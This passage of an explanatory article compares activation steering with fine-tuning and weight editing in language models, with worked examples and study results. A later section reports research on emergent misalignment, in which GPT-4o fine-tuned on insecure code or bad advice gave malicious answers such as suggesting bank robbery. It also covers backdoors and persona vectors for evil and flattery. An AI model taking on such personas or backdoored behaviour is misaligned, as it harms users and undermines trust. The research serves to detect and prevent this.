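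Turner and colleagues also suggest why steering might do something that prompting can't. Suppose a model has learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may be capable of both eloquence and mathematics, but there may be no prompt that makes it write eloquent mathematics, because it has learned that the two don't occur together. Changing the activations might turn on both at once. This is a good argument for trying steering, but the wedding and sentiment experiments don't test whether steering can do what prompting can't.

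The effects on toxicity were much smaller. For OPT, an open model, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8. For Llama 3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with little change in perplexity.

Two prompts can also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. The team made another vector by subtracting the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly". With it, the model wrote about a programme on "how you're supposed to talk about weddings". The method subtracts activations position by position, and the extra words "do not" shift every later word, including "talk", so the effect of "talk" may not have cancelled.

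### Averaging over many examples

Using more examples makes such accidents less important. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, averages the differences over many pairs, as Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. For N pairs, with xᵢ⁺ showing the property and xᵢ⁻ showing its opposite,

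v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻))

Differences that vary at random from pair to pair mostly cancel out, but recurring ones remain, such as the tendency of contracts to be about money.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions. If the average for informal messages is (1.0, 0.4) and the average for formal ones is (0.2, 1.4), then

v = (1.0, 0.4) − (0.2, 1.4) = (0.8, −1.0)

Suppose the model is about to greet someone, with h = (1.0, 0.5), and that we add the vector with α = 0.5:

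h′ = (1.0, 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.8, −1.0) = (1.4, 0.0)

Let "hey" read out along (1, −1) and "greetings" along (−1, 1), so that each word's score is the product of h with its direction. Before steering, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of choosing "hey" over "greetings" is

1 / (1 + exp(−1.0)) ≈ 73%

After steering, the scores are 1.4 and −1.4, which gives

1 / (1 + exp(−2.8)) ≈ 94%

Setting α to −0.5 instead moves h to (0.6, 1.0) and lowers the probability of "hey" to 31%. In a real model, many layers may come between the steering and the choice of word, so one can't calculate the result this directly.

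In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) computed style vectors without needing matched pairs. They averaged the activations for texts in one style and subtracted the average for texts in the other styles. They made vectors for sentiment from restaurant reviews, for six emotions from Reddit comments, and for Shakespearean English from Shakespeare's lines and modern translations of them. They also tried optimizing vectors as Subramani and colleagues had, but this worked less well and took about 150 hours for the reviews alone, while recording activations took at most eight hours.

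Researchers added the vectors to three middle layers of Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, while it answered 99 questions. Automatic classifiers detected clear shifts in sentiment and emotion in its answers to the 49 open questions, such as a request to describe a piece of artwork. Almost nothing changed in its answers to the 50 factual questions, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?"

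The team published an example of a vector that added an unwanted subject, food. They asked the model about a typical family's day in 1980 and steered it to be positive, and it described "a delicious breakfast", a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. Food may have remained after the positive and negative examples were subtracted, even though both sets were restaurant reviews, because favourable reviews dwell on the food and unfavourable ones on the service.

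The Shakespeare vector also changed more than style. When asked to define happiness, the model described a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow" and added that the soul commends itself to the Lord. The answer became religious as well as old-fashioned.

### What readers notice

Most studies of steering have used automatic classifiers to judge the output. In January 2026, Diallo and colleagues, from the same group at the German Aerospace Center, published what they describe as the first evaluation by people. They made vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments and added them to every layer of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model responded to 19 open-ended prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business, at eight values of α from 0 to 0.35.

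Each of 190 people read all 48 texts for one prompt. They rated, from 0 to 7, how strongly each text conveyed each of the six emotions and how easy it was to understand. The table gives the average rating for the emotion the vector was meant to increase.

| Emotion | No steering | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
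| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Five of the six emotions became noticeably stronger. Joy peaked at a rating of 4.63 at α = 0.30 and then fell. The vector for surprise did not work, although the researchers had far more examples of surprise than of fear or disgust.

For disgust, fear, anger and surprise, the strengths that produced the highest ratings also made the texts harder to understand. This began once α passed about 0.15 to 0.2. The team left out strengths above 0.35 because they had often produced incoherent text in preliminary tests, so roughly the lower half of the range in the study was usable. The large effect sizes in the abstract, such as 0.616 for disgust, compare the six target emotions averaged over all strengths, so they do not measure how precisely α controls an emotion.

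Readers also noticed emotions that the vectors were not meant to add. For example, texts steered towards anger seemed more disgusted and sadder. An automatic classifier mostly did not detect these extra emotions, though it tracked the intended emotion closely in most cases. Studies that rely on such classifiers may therefore make steering look more selective than it is.

This is good evidence that people can perceive the effects of steering and that its strength matters. But the researchers used "style" to mean emotional tone, which is easier to notice than an author's habits. Their prompts were also open-ended, so the model had no fixed content to preserve.

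### Imitating an author

Tran and colleagues set a harder task in September 2026. A model had to rewrite one person's text in another person's style without changing its meaning, given only a sample of the other person's writing. They tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion on Reddit posts, tweets and longer pieces.

The researchers combined their directions for four aspects of style (tone, perspective, structure and figurative language), giving more weight to components that were large and consistent across aspects. Preparing a vector for an author took 16 rewrites of the sample and about half a minute.

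They compared the method with Konen and colleagues' style vectors and with steering along a single direction for each author. These are the results for Qwen on Reddit posts, using two automatic measures for which higher is better:

| Method | Match to the author's style | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Style vectors | 0.512 | 0.729 |
| Single direction | 0.655 | 0.770 |
| Four aspects combined | 0.678 | 0.821 |

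Using four aspects usually matched the author's style only slightly better than using a single direction, but it preserved more of the meaning. When Llama rewrote tweets, however, the style score rose from 0.567 with a single direction to 0.763 with four aspects, while the meaning score fell from 0.704 to 0.551.

The team also asked people to compare Qwen's steered rewrites with those of TinyStyler, a system trained specifically to imitate authors. Excluding ties, people preferred the steered rewrites in 114 of 185 judgements, or 61.6%. TinyStyler should have had an advantage, since its training data included part of the same collection of Reddit posts. When GPT-4.1 judged the rewrites, it chose the steered ones 71% of the time for Reddit posts, 81% for tweets and 94% for longer pieces.

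It's hard to say how much of this preference is due to steering. On Reddit posts, TinyStyler's output was on average 4.4 times as long as the original text, compared with 1.26 times for the steered Qwen, and readers may have disliked the extra length. The two systems are also built on different language models. In a separate test where only formality had to change, Tran and colleagues' method had a smaller advantage over TinyStyler. They had expected this, since combining several aspects should help most when a style has several.

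### Choosing where the vector comes from

Style vectors come from a model's activations as it reads existing text, on the assumption that activations from reading angry text will help it write angry text. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their 20 targets included styles, such as using many emojis, and subjects, such as cats and coffee.

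To make a vector for emojis, for example, one could use an instruction to answer with many emojis followed by a question, a finished answer full of emojis, or all of these together. One could then read the activations at the last token or average them over the whole text. Ye and colleagues varied only these choices, testing every combination. They counted an output as a success only if it showed the target and was still readable. The table gives average success rates at the best layers and strength for each combination.

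| Text used to make the vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best vectors came from the point just before the model started to answer, when the text had no emojis, and the worst came from finished answers full of them. Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what a model has already written from what it is about to write. If the task is to give the opposite of "big", the activations just before the answer must contain whatever makes the model write "small". After the model has written "small", the activations no longer need to contain it. In a separate test on 16 tasks of this kind, vectors from before the answer worked far better than vectors from after it.

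This also helps to explain why vectors made from finished text sometimes work. Partway through an emoji-filled answer, the model is preparing to write more emojis, and averaging its activations over the answer captures some of that preparation. Vectors made from an instruction, question and answer together had a 52% success rate on Gemma. When the researchers removed the component that matched the activations before an answer, the rate fell to 31%.

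The activations before an answer also reflect the question and the format of the conversation. To remove these influences, the researchers subtracted the activations for the same question and half-written answer without the instruction or examples. For Gemma, averaging these differences succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 29% for averaging the activations alone and 60% when ordinary contrasting examples were subtracted.

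All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best of many settings. They still suggest that averaging finished texts, as Konen and colleagues did, is a poor choice when an instruction can produce the desired writing. It may be the only choice for an author's style, because often we have only a sample of writing, and few people could write an instruction that describes an author's habits completely.

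### Choosing the strength

A vector from a good source can still ruin the text if α is too large. When Konen and colleagues steered Alpaca strongly towards sadness, it described a fictional character as "an elderly woman with a sadly sadly sadly" and kept repeating the word.

In the two-dimensional example, steering raises the score of "hey" by 1.8α at every position in the sentence. With α = 3, this multiplies the odds of "hey" by about 220 against any word whose score the vector doesn't change. That would be enough to make "hey" the most likely word in many places where it makes no sense, including right after another "hey".

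A small α can fail too. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved activations in small steps in a chosen direction and measured how far apart the results were several layers later. In some regions, which they call basins, the layers drew nearby activations closer together. At the boundaries between basins, a small step made a large difference. Activations from real text lay inside the basins, so later layers would tend to shrink a small change to them.

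If this is right, later layers partly undo a small push, and steering works when it moves an activation into another basin. A push can also overshoot. This account could explain why Subramani and colleagues' sentence about an excellent taste did not change at first and then changed suddenly.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. They subtracted the average activation for English Wikipedia articles from the average for Chinese ones and added the difference at layer 16. They compared ways of setting α on 10,000 tokens of English web text. The remaining tokens in each row were neutral, such as punctuation.

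| How they set α | Chinese next token | Non-Chinese next token |
|---|---|---|
| Full difference between the averages | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One strength tuned on Wikipedia | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen each time to reach the next basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength each time | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming for a basin did better than any fixed strength tested, but most of the improvement came from tuning α once. Even the best possible strength sometimes failed, mainly when the model was in the middle of an English word. The experiment measured only the next token. It also used languages written in different scripts, which are unusually easy to tell apart. Formality varies by degree, so it may not have such clear boundaries.

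The right strength also depends on the prompt. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that each text has its own ideal direction for introducing a concept, and that a shared vector v only partly follows it. With v = (0.8, −1.0) as before, if the ideal direction for one text is (0.6, −0.8), v moves the activations 1.28 along it and only 0.04 at right angles to it. If the ideal direction for another text is (1, 0), the same vector moves them 0.8 along it and 1.0 at right angles.

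The part of a steering vector at right angles to the ideal direction has mixed effects. Gao and colleagues studied 100 concepts in two models. They estimated the ideal direction for each prompt by comparing the prompt with a version that asked for the concept, then reduced the part of the steering vector at right angles to that direction. When they left more of this part in, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but so did the breakdown of the text. Removing it completely gave the most stable text.

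They also checked whether prompts with similar ideal directions needed similar strengths, and found essentially no relationship (a correlation of −0.034). They explain this by saying that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so two prompts can need the same overall change for different reasons and respond differently to the same vector. The result fits this explanation, but the strength at which a concept first appears in a single output is a noisy measure, and that noise would also weaken any correlation.

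Someone who wants a particular effect has to find α by trial. In Tran and colleagues' tests with a fixed strength, the output matched an author's style best at an α of about 0.5, and above that the meaning deteriorated sharply. They therefore had a program search for a suitable strength for each text. It raises α until the output starts to repeat itself or fails to end, then steps back and refines the value. This matched the author's style about as well as the best fixed strength and preserved more of the meaning, but the model has to generate each text several times.

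## What is the difference between adjusting parameters and steering a concept?

Fine-tuning and activation steering both affect what a model writes by changing its activations. They differ mainly in how much the change depends on the text and whether anyone knows what the change represents.

In the 2021 prompt that Bergal and Beckstead published, Olah wrote that a theory of a network would ideally predict the effects of changing its parameters. He added that some changes have simple effects that follow from the circuit, but that this often isn't the case, even for a part of the network that one fully understands.

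Adjusting parameters is difficult partly because a weight has no fixed effect. Increasing the weight between two neurons by 0.1 changes the second neuron's input by 0.1 times the first neuron's activation, which differs from token to token. The first neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, like the neuron for wheels, women and trees in Olah's example. If a developer weakens the connection between that neuron and a neuron for nurses to make the model less biased, the change will also affect sentences about wheels and trees, and later layers may amplify or cancel the effect.

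### From a weight change to a steering vector

Each weight matrix W multiplies some vector of activations x. If training adds ΔW to the matrix, the layer computes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The second term is the change in the activations. It contains x, so the same weight change has different effects on different texts.

Many layers also add a bias, which is a vector of constants b. If training changes only the bias, the layer computes

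Wx + (b + Δb) = (Wx + b) + Δb

It now adds the same vector Δb at every token of every text, and this is activation steering. A developer could steer GPT-3 by adding αv to the constant b₂ in one of its feed-forward layers, because the output of that layer goes straight into the residual stream. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this fact to treat fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as cases of a single formula:

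change in activations = m₁ΔWx + m₂Δb

Here m₁ and m₂ set the strength of each part. Steering has only the second term and LoRA usually has only the first.

The simplest weight change that depends on the text is a rank-one change, which multiplies a column u by a row kᵀ:

(W + ukᵀ)x = Wx + (k · x)u

The layer adds the vector u in proportion to how far x points along k. So k determines when the change applies, and u determines what it adds. With k = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3), the rank-one change and a steering vector equal to u have these effects:

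| Input x | k · x | Added by the rank-one change | Added by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (0, 6) | (0, 3) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (0, −3) | (0, 3) |

If u made text more formal and k detected business letters, the rank-one change would make letters more formal and leave most text messages alone. Any text whose activations point away from k would become less formal, a possible side effect shown in the last row.

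A rank-r LoRA correction is a sum of r such changes, each with its own k and u. A neuron's key and value play much the same roles as k and u, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

The changes also differ greatly in how many numbers are needed to specify them. For the matrix W₂ in one of GPT-3's feed-forward layers, a steering vector takes 12,288 numbers, a rank-one change takes 61,440, and an unrestricted weight change takes about 604 million. The extra numbers allow a weight change to affect different texts differently, but they also give a researcher far more to explain.

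### How the two compare in practice

| | Steering vector | Weight change from training |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Adds the same vector to every text | Varies with the text, in ways that training determines |
| Permanence | Lasts while the program keeps adding it | Stays in the model |
| Reversibility | Stop adding it | Subtract it, if the developer kept a record |
| New knowledge | Probably limited to what the model already represents | Can add facts |
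| Does the thing changed have a name? | Usually a concept chosen in advance | Usually not |

Both parameter adjustments and steering can be permanent or temporary, and the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. A developer can make a steering vector permanent by storing it in a bias, or keep a LoRA correction in a separate file and load it only when needed. But steering makes it easier to vary the strength of the change within a text, for example to make only the last paragraph more formal.

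A more basic difference is that adjusting parameters can add new knowledge to a model. Suppose someone wants a model to write that the Space Needle is in Paris. A steering vector for Paris would push every sentence towards Paris, including sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge. Adding the new fact requires a change that takes effect when the model processes "Space Needle" and at few other times, which a constant vector can't provide.

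Steering can still achieve a lot when the model already has the relevant ability. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained steering vectors on mathematics problems. The vectors improved accuracy about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly all the combinations of model and dataset tested, and LoRA usually closed whatever gap remained. The paper's working assumption is that a steering vector can amplify features a model already has but cannot create new ones. The results are consistent with this assumption but don't test it, because a fair test would need a task for which the model had no useful features.

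### Editing a single fact

Researchers can change a model's weights without training it on many examples. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, then calculated a weight change to replace that fact. Their method, ROME, uses interpretation to guide a parameter adjustment.

To find the place, they ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, it predicted "Seattle", and they recorded its activations. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the words "Space Needle", which made the right answer less probable. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one vector to its value from the first run, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Vig and colleagues had used the same kind of swap to study gender bias.

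Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward layer's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts when the model processes the last token of a subject's name.

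ROME then edits the second matrix W of one such layer. It needs a key k\*, which represents the Space Needle, and a value v\*, which makes the model answer "Paris". The key is the average activation of the layer's neurons at the end of the name, taken over 50 short random openings. The program finds the value by optimization, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

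Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

This is a rank-one change, with Λ as u and C⁻¹k\* as k. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C records which directions are common among the layer's keys in Wikipedia text, and it limits how much the edit affects them.

A small example shows why C matters. Let k\* = (1, 1), and suppose the first of these two numbers is often large in ordinary text, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* = (1/9, 1), and an unrelated text with the key (3, 0) receives

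(3 × 1/9) / (1/9 + 1) = 30%

of the correction meant for the Space Needle. Without C, it would receive 3/2, or 150%.

On a test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing, 99.8% after an edit with ROME, and 99.6% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, so a single fact is easy to insert either way. ROME did better on a harder test that used false statements. Its edits carried over to rewordings of the statement and left other facts alone, whereas the competing methods did well on one of these and badly on the other. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later questioned whether locating where the model stores a fact was what made the edits work.

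A ROME edit is also easier to detect than ordinary fine-tuning because it leaves a rank-one pattern in the weights, which fine-tuning does not. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this pattern to identify the edited layer.

ROME suits facts because the subject's name is a cue that the fact is relevant. Register has no such cue, since a model writing a contract has to stay formal at every token. A change that applied only after certain words would be of little use here, so the indiscriminate effect of a steering vector is less of a disadvantage.

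### Methods between the two

Several methods combine features of steering and fine-tuning. *ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, leaves the model's weights frozen and trains a small function that edits the activations:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Ah + c − Rh)

The rows of R are a few directions at right angles to each other, and Rh gives the position of h along them. Ah + c is the target position learned in training. The edit moves h to that position and leaves the part of h at right angles to these directions unchanged.

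Let R = (1, 0), A = (0, 0.5), c = 2 and h = (5, 4). The current position is 5 and the new position is 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, so h becomes (4, 4). If A were zero, the method would always set the first number in h to 2, much as Suau and colleagues held GPT-2's expert units at fixed values.

ReFT applies its function only at some tokens near the beginning and end of the prompt. It trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA and did better on tests of common sense, language understanding and following instructions. ReFT works on activations, but it isn't concept steering in the sense used here, because training chooses the directions in R and nobody has to know what they represent.

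Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked how far changes to activations can replace changes to weights. They showed that small changes of either kind have nearly the same effect on a feed-forward layer, apart from one term that steering the layer's input cannot reproduce. They therefore steered the residual stream after each layer had added to it, using changes that can depend on the text. On average, this came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters.

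For larger changes, Adila and colleagues prove that each method can do things the other cannot. A simplified layer takes a number x and adds F(x) to it, where F sets negative numbers to zero. The task is to turn its output, x + F(x), into 2x + F(x):

| Method | What it can produce | x = 1 (target 3) | x = −1 (target −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the layer's output weight | x + aF(x) | 3, with a = 2 | −1, whatever a is |
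| Scaling the activations afterwards | b(x + F(x)) | 3, with b = 1.5 | −1.5, with b = 1.5 |
| Both | b(x + aF(x)) | 3, with a = 0.5 and b = 2 | −2, with a = 0.5 and b = 2 |

Changing a layer's weights can alter its output, F(x), but not the input x that bypasses the layer. Scaling the activations can't adjust x and F(x) separately. On real tasks, training both together outperformed the better of the two methods by up to 3.8%.

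Weight arithmetic approaches the same middle ground from the side of the weights. After fine-tuning, a developer can subtract the original weights from the new ones and add back a multiple of the difference:

W + m(W_tuned − W)

Setting m = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, m = 0.5 halves the change from fine-tuning, and a negative m reverses the direction of the change. So m adjusts the strength of fine-tuning, as α does for a steering vector.

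Xu and colleagues compared the effect of such a setting for weight changes, LoRA corrections and steering vectors in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. For each question they had one response that showed a concept, such as seeking power, and a matching response that showed the opposite. From the probabilities P₊ and P₋ that the model gave to the two, they calculated

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

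utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

With all three methods, preference for the concept at first rose in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength grew in either direction. So steering is not the only method that damages a text when applied strongly. The utility score is crude, though, because it penalizes sensible responses that use different words.

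### When training changes more than intended

Fine-tuning can affect writing that has nothing to do with the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested how general the effect is. They produced 6,000 questions in each of eight further subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and had a model write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked it 44 questions designed to reveal malicious intent.

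Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice. In mixes of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

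To find out what had changed, the OpenAI team compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Olah's prompt had proposed such comparisons, called "model diffing", so that researchers would need to examine only the differences between two models. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer and picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They added each feature's direction to the original model and kept the ten that most increased misalignment. Subtracting these directions from the misaligned models reduced misalignment.

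The strongest feature was most active on offensive speech by morally dubious characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activity distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It also gave an early warning, becoming clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

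Most of the other nine features concern ways of writing, such as sarcastic advice, sarcasm in fiction, understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. Many stay active over long stretches of a document and don't depend on particular words, as one would expect of features for register or style. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in the sarcasm-in-fiction feature and gave more absurd or satirical answers, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement feature.

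The OpenAI team suggest that GPT-4o had already learned from its original training data to write as many kinds of character. Training it on bad car advice strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character, because that makes the advice more probable, and the character then appears in answers on other subjects. Rewarding a model for wrong answers had a similar effect, even though a reward contains far less information than a written example. This supports the idea that training selected something the model could already do.

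The features explain only part of what happened. Each kind of bad data led to its own mix of harmful behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixes. The study was also an easy case, since the team knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Further training can therefore hide the broad effect of a weight change without removing the change itself.

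Other researchers have found related features in smaller models. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* reports that versions of Llama and Qwen have features for villains and for manipulating people into doubting themselves. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) refined the comparison to cancel out features that change simply because the training data are about a particular subject. A follow-up from OpenAI, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found features that protect a model against misalignment.

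It is less certain how much a single direction can account for. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took a persona direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another version that shared only its original training. This made 2.83% of the answers misaligned, so the direction had an effect, but a small one in this setting. They also found that whether fine-tuning uses the direction depends on the training method, so the training data alone is not enough to predict the result.

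### Predicting and limiting the shift

If training strengthens features that have names, developers can watch those features and try to hold them in place. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes such an attempt with two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Given a trait's name and description, a program wrote prompts to bring out the trait or its opposite, then computed a steering vector, called a persona vector, from the two sets of responses. The researchers concentrated on evil, flattery and making up facts, but also experimented with politeness and humour, which are closer to style.

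They then fine-tuned the models on data, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, that caused unwanted traits, and compared two remedies. The first was to subtract the persona vector from the activations after training. This reduced the trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The second remedy was to add the vector for the unwanted trait during training. Suppose that fitting the data requires a shift of 3 along the vector v. If the program adds 3v itself, the weights don't have to change in that direction:

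shift needed (3v) = shift added by the program (3v) + shift learned by the weights (0)

After training, the program stops adding v, so the model's activations are no longer shifted. Adding v during training limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU. This method combines the two approaches by using a named direction to control the effect of changing the weights.

Persona vectors can also help predict the shift before training. Anthropic used the activations each example produced to estimate how much that example would increase a trait, and tested the estimates on a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the examples with the highest estimates showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and models trained on those with the lowest estimates usually showed less. The method worked even after a language model had removed the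 examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples were unexpected, such as requests for romantic role-play, which activated the vector for flattery, and answers to vague questions, which made the model more likely to make things up.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used activations for prediction. They recorded the activations for each test question before any harmful fine-tuning, and found that these partly predicted how misaligned the answer to that question would be afterwards.

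### Fine-tuning reuses existing neurons

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked for the same kind of reuse in individual neurons by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had deliberately trained hidden behaviours into the fine-tuned models. Some had emergent misalignment, some had backdoors, which are behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, and some had picked up a trait from training data that seemed unrelated to it.

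They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. The changes in the neurons also helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviours from the weights. This is encouraging for Olah's idea of comparing two models, although deliberately trained behaviours are probably easier to find than the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning on varied data.

This comparison makes sense only if a neuron has a reasonably clear function, which work on polysemanticity had put in doubt. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons are easier to interpret by what they add to the residual stream than by what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model activates on texts about both password cracking and the New Testament, but it adds the token "John" in both cases, first for the program John the Ripper and then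 for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

They also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. So even a permanent change to the weights may not permanently change what a model can write.

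### A difference of kind or of degree?

In the equations, adjusting parameters and steering a concept appear to differ in degree. A steering vector is a weight change that adds the same vector to the activations whatever the text is. What a rank-one change adds depends on one direction in the activations, and what full fine-tuning adds can depend on many.

Training also often produces something close to a steering vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that had generalised from facts scattered through their fine-tuning data. In many cases LoRA had essentially added a constant vector that pushed the model towards a general concept. Steering vectors trained from scratch produced the same generalisations. One even worked for a backdoor, although a backdoor would seem to require a change that applies only when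 the trigger is present. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extended the approach to models trained on insecure code, recovering the fine-tuned behaviour with a single vector.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found a consistent difference. When the researchers added this difference to the activations as a steering vector, the model wrote text similar to the fine-tuning data. A nearly constant change applies to every text, including those the developers never considered, which helps explain why training on one subject can affect all the others.

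But "nearly constant" leaves out how the shift varies with the text. Zhang and colleagues found only moderate to high similarity between the shifts that fine-tuning caused on training questions and on test questions. The results of Adila and colleagues also show that the two methods are not interchangeable in general, and ROME depends on a weight change that applies to one subject and hardly at all to others. The methods therefore differ in what they can do, but these differences still lie on a scale from no dependence on the text to a great deal.

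The stronger argument for a difference of kind concerns how people choose the change. In concept steering they start from a representation they have identified, and in ordinary fine-tuning they start from examples and let training find the change. This difference does not line up with the one between weights and activations:

| | Chosen from an identified representation | Chosen by training on examples |
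|---|---|---|
| Changes activations | Persona vectors | ReFT, trained steering vectors |
| Changes weights | ROME | LoRA, full fine-tuning |

For someone who wants to control writing by understanding the model, knowing what a change represents matters more than whether the change is made to parameters or activations. A steering vector trained on a thousand formal letters would have only 12,288 numbers in GPT-3 and would be easy to remove. But nobody would know whether it represented formality, letters or the business the letters discussed.

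## Did researchers find named controls inside large models?

Making a steering vector requires choosing a concept and finding a way to isolate it. Since 2023 researchers have also tried listing the concepts a model already represents, labelling them and using them as controls. They have extracted millions of features this way, and turning some of them up changes what a model writes about. Named controls for register are rarer and less precise. So far researchers have at most used these methods to describe an author's style, not to control it.

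### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known method, the sparse autoencoder, grew out of the superposition hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons. A list of its features would then have to be longer than a list of its neurons. Yun and colleagues had made such a list for BERT in 2021. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the sparse autoencoder, a simpler technique, to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so no short label could describe it.

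A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes an activation vector x and rewrites it in two steps. It begins by computing a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The network then multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training chooses all the vectors and constants to minimize

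‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Like the objective of Yun and colleagues, this adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error.

Suppose x = (3, 4), b is zero, and the directions include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network could write x as 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5(0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Both reproduce x exactly, so training favours the single feature. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths.

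Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and produced lists of 512 to 131,072 features. They avoided more powerful methods partly because these might find features that the model itself cannot access, and such features would make poor controls.

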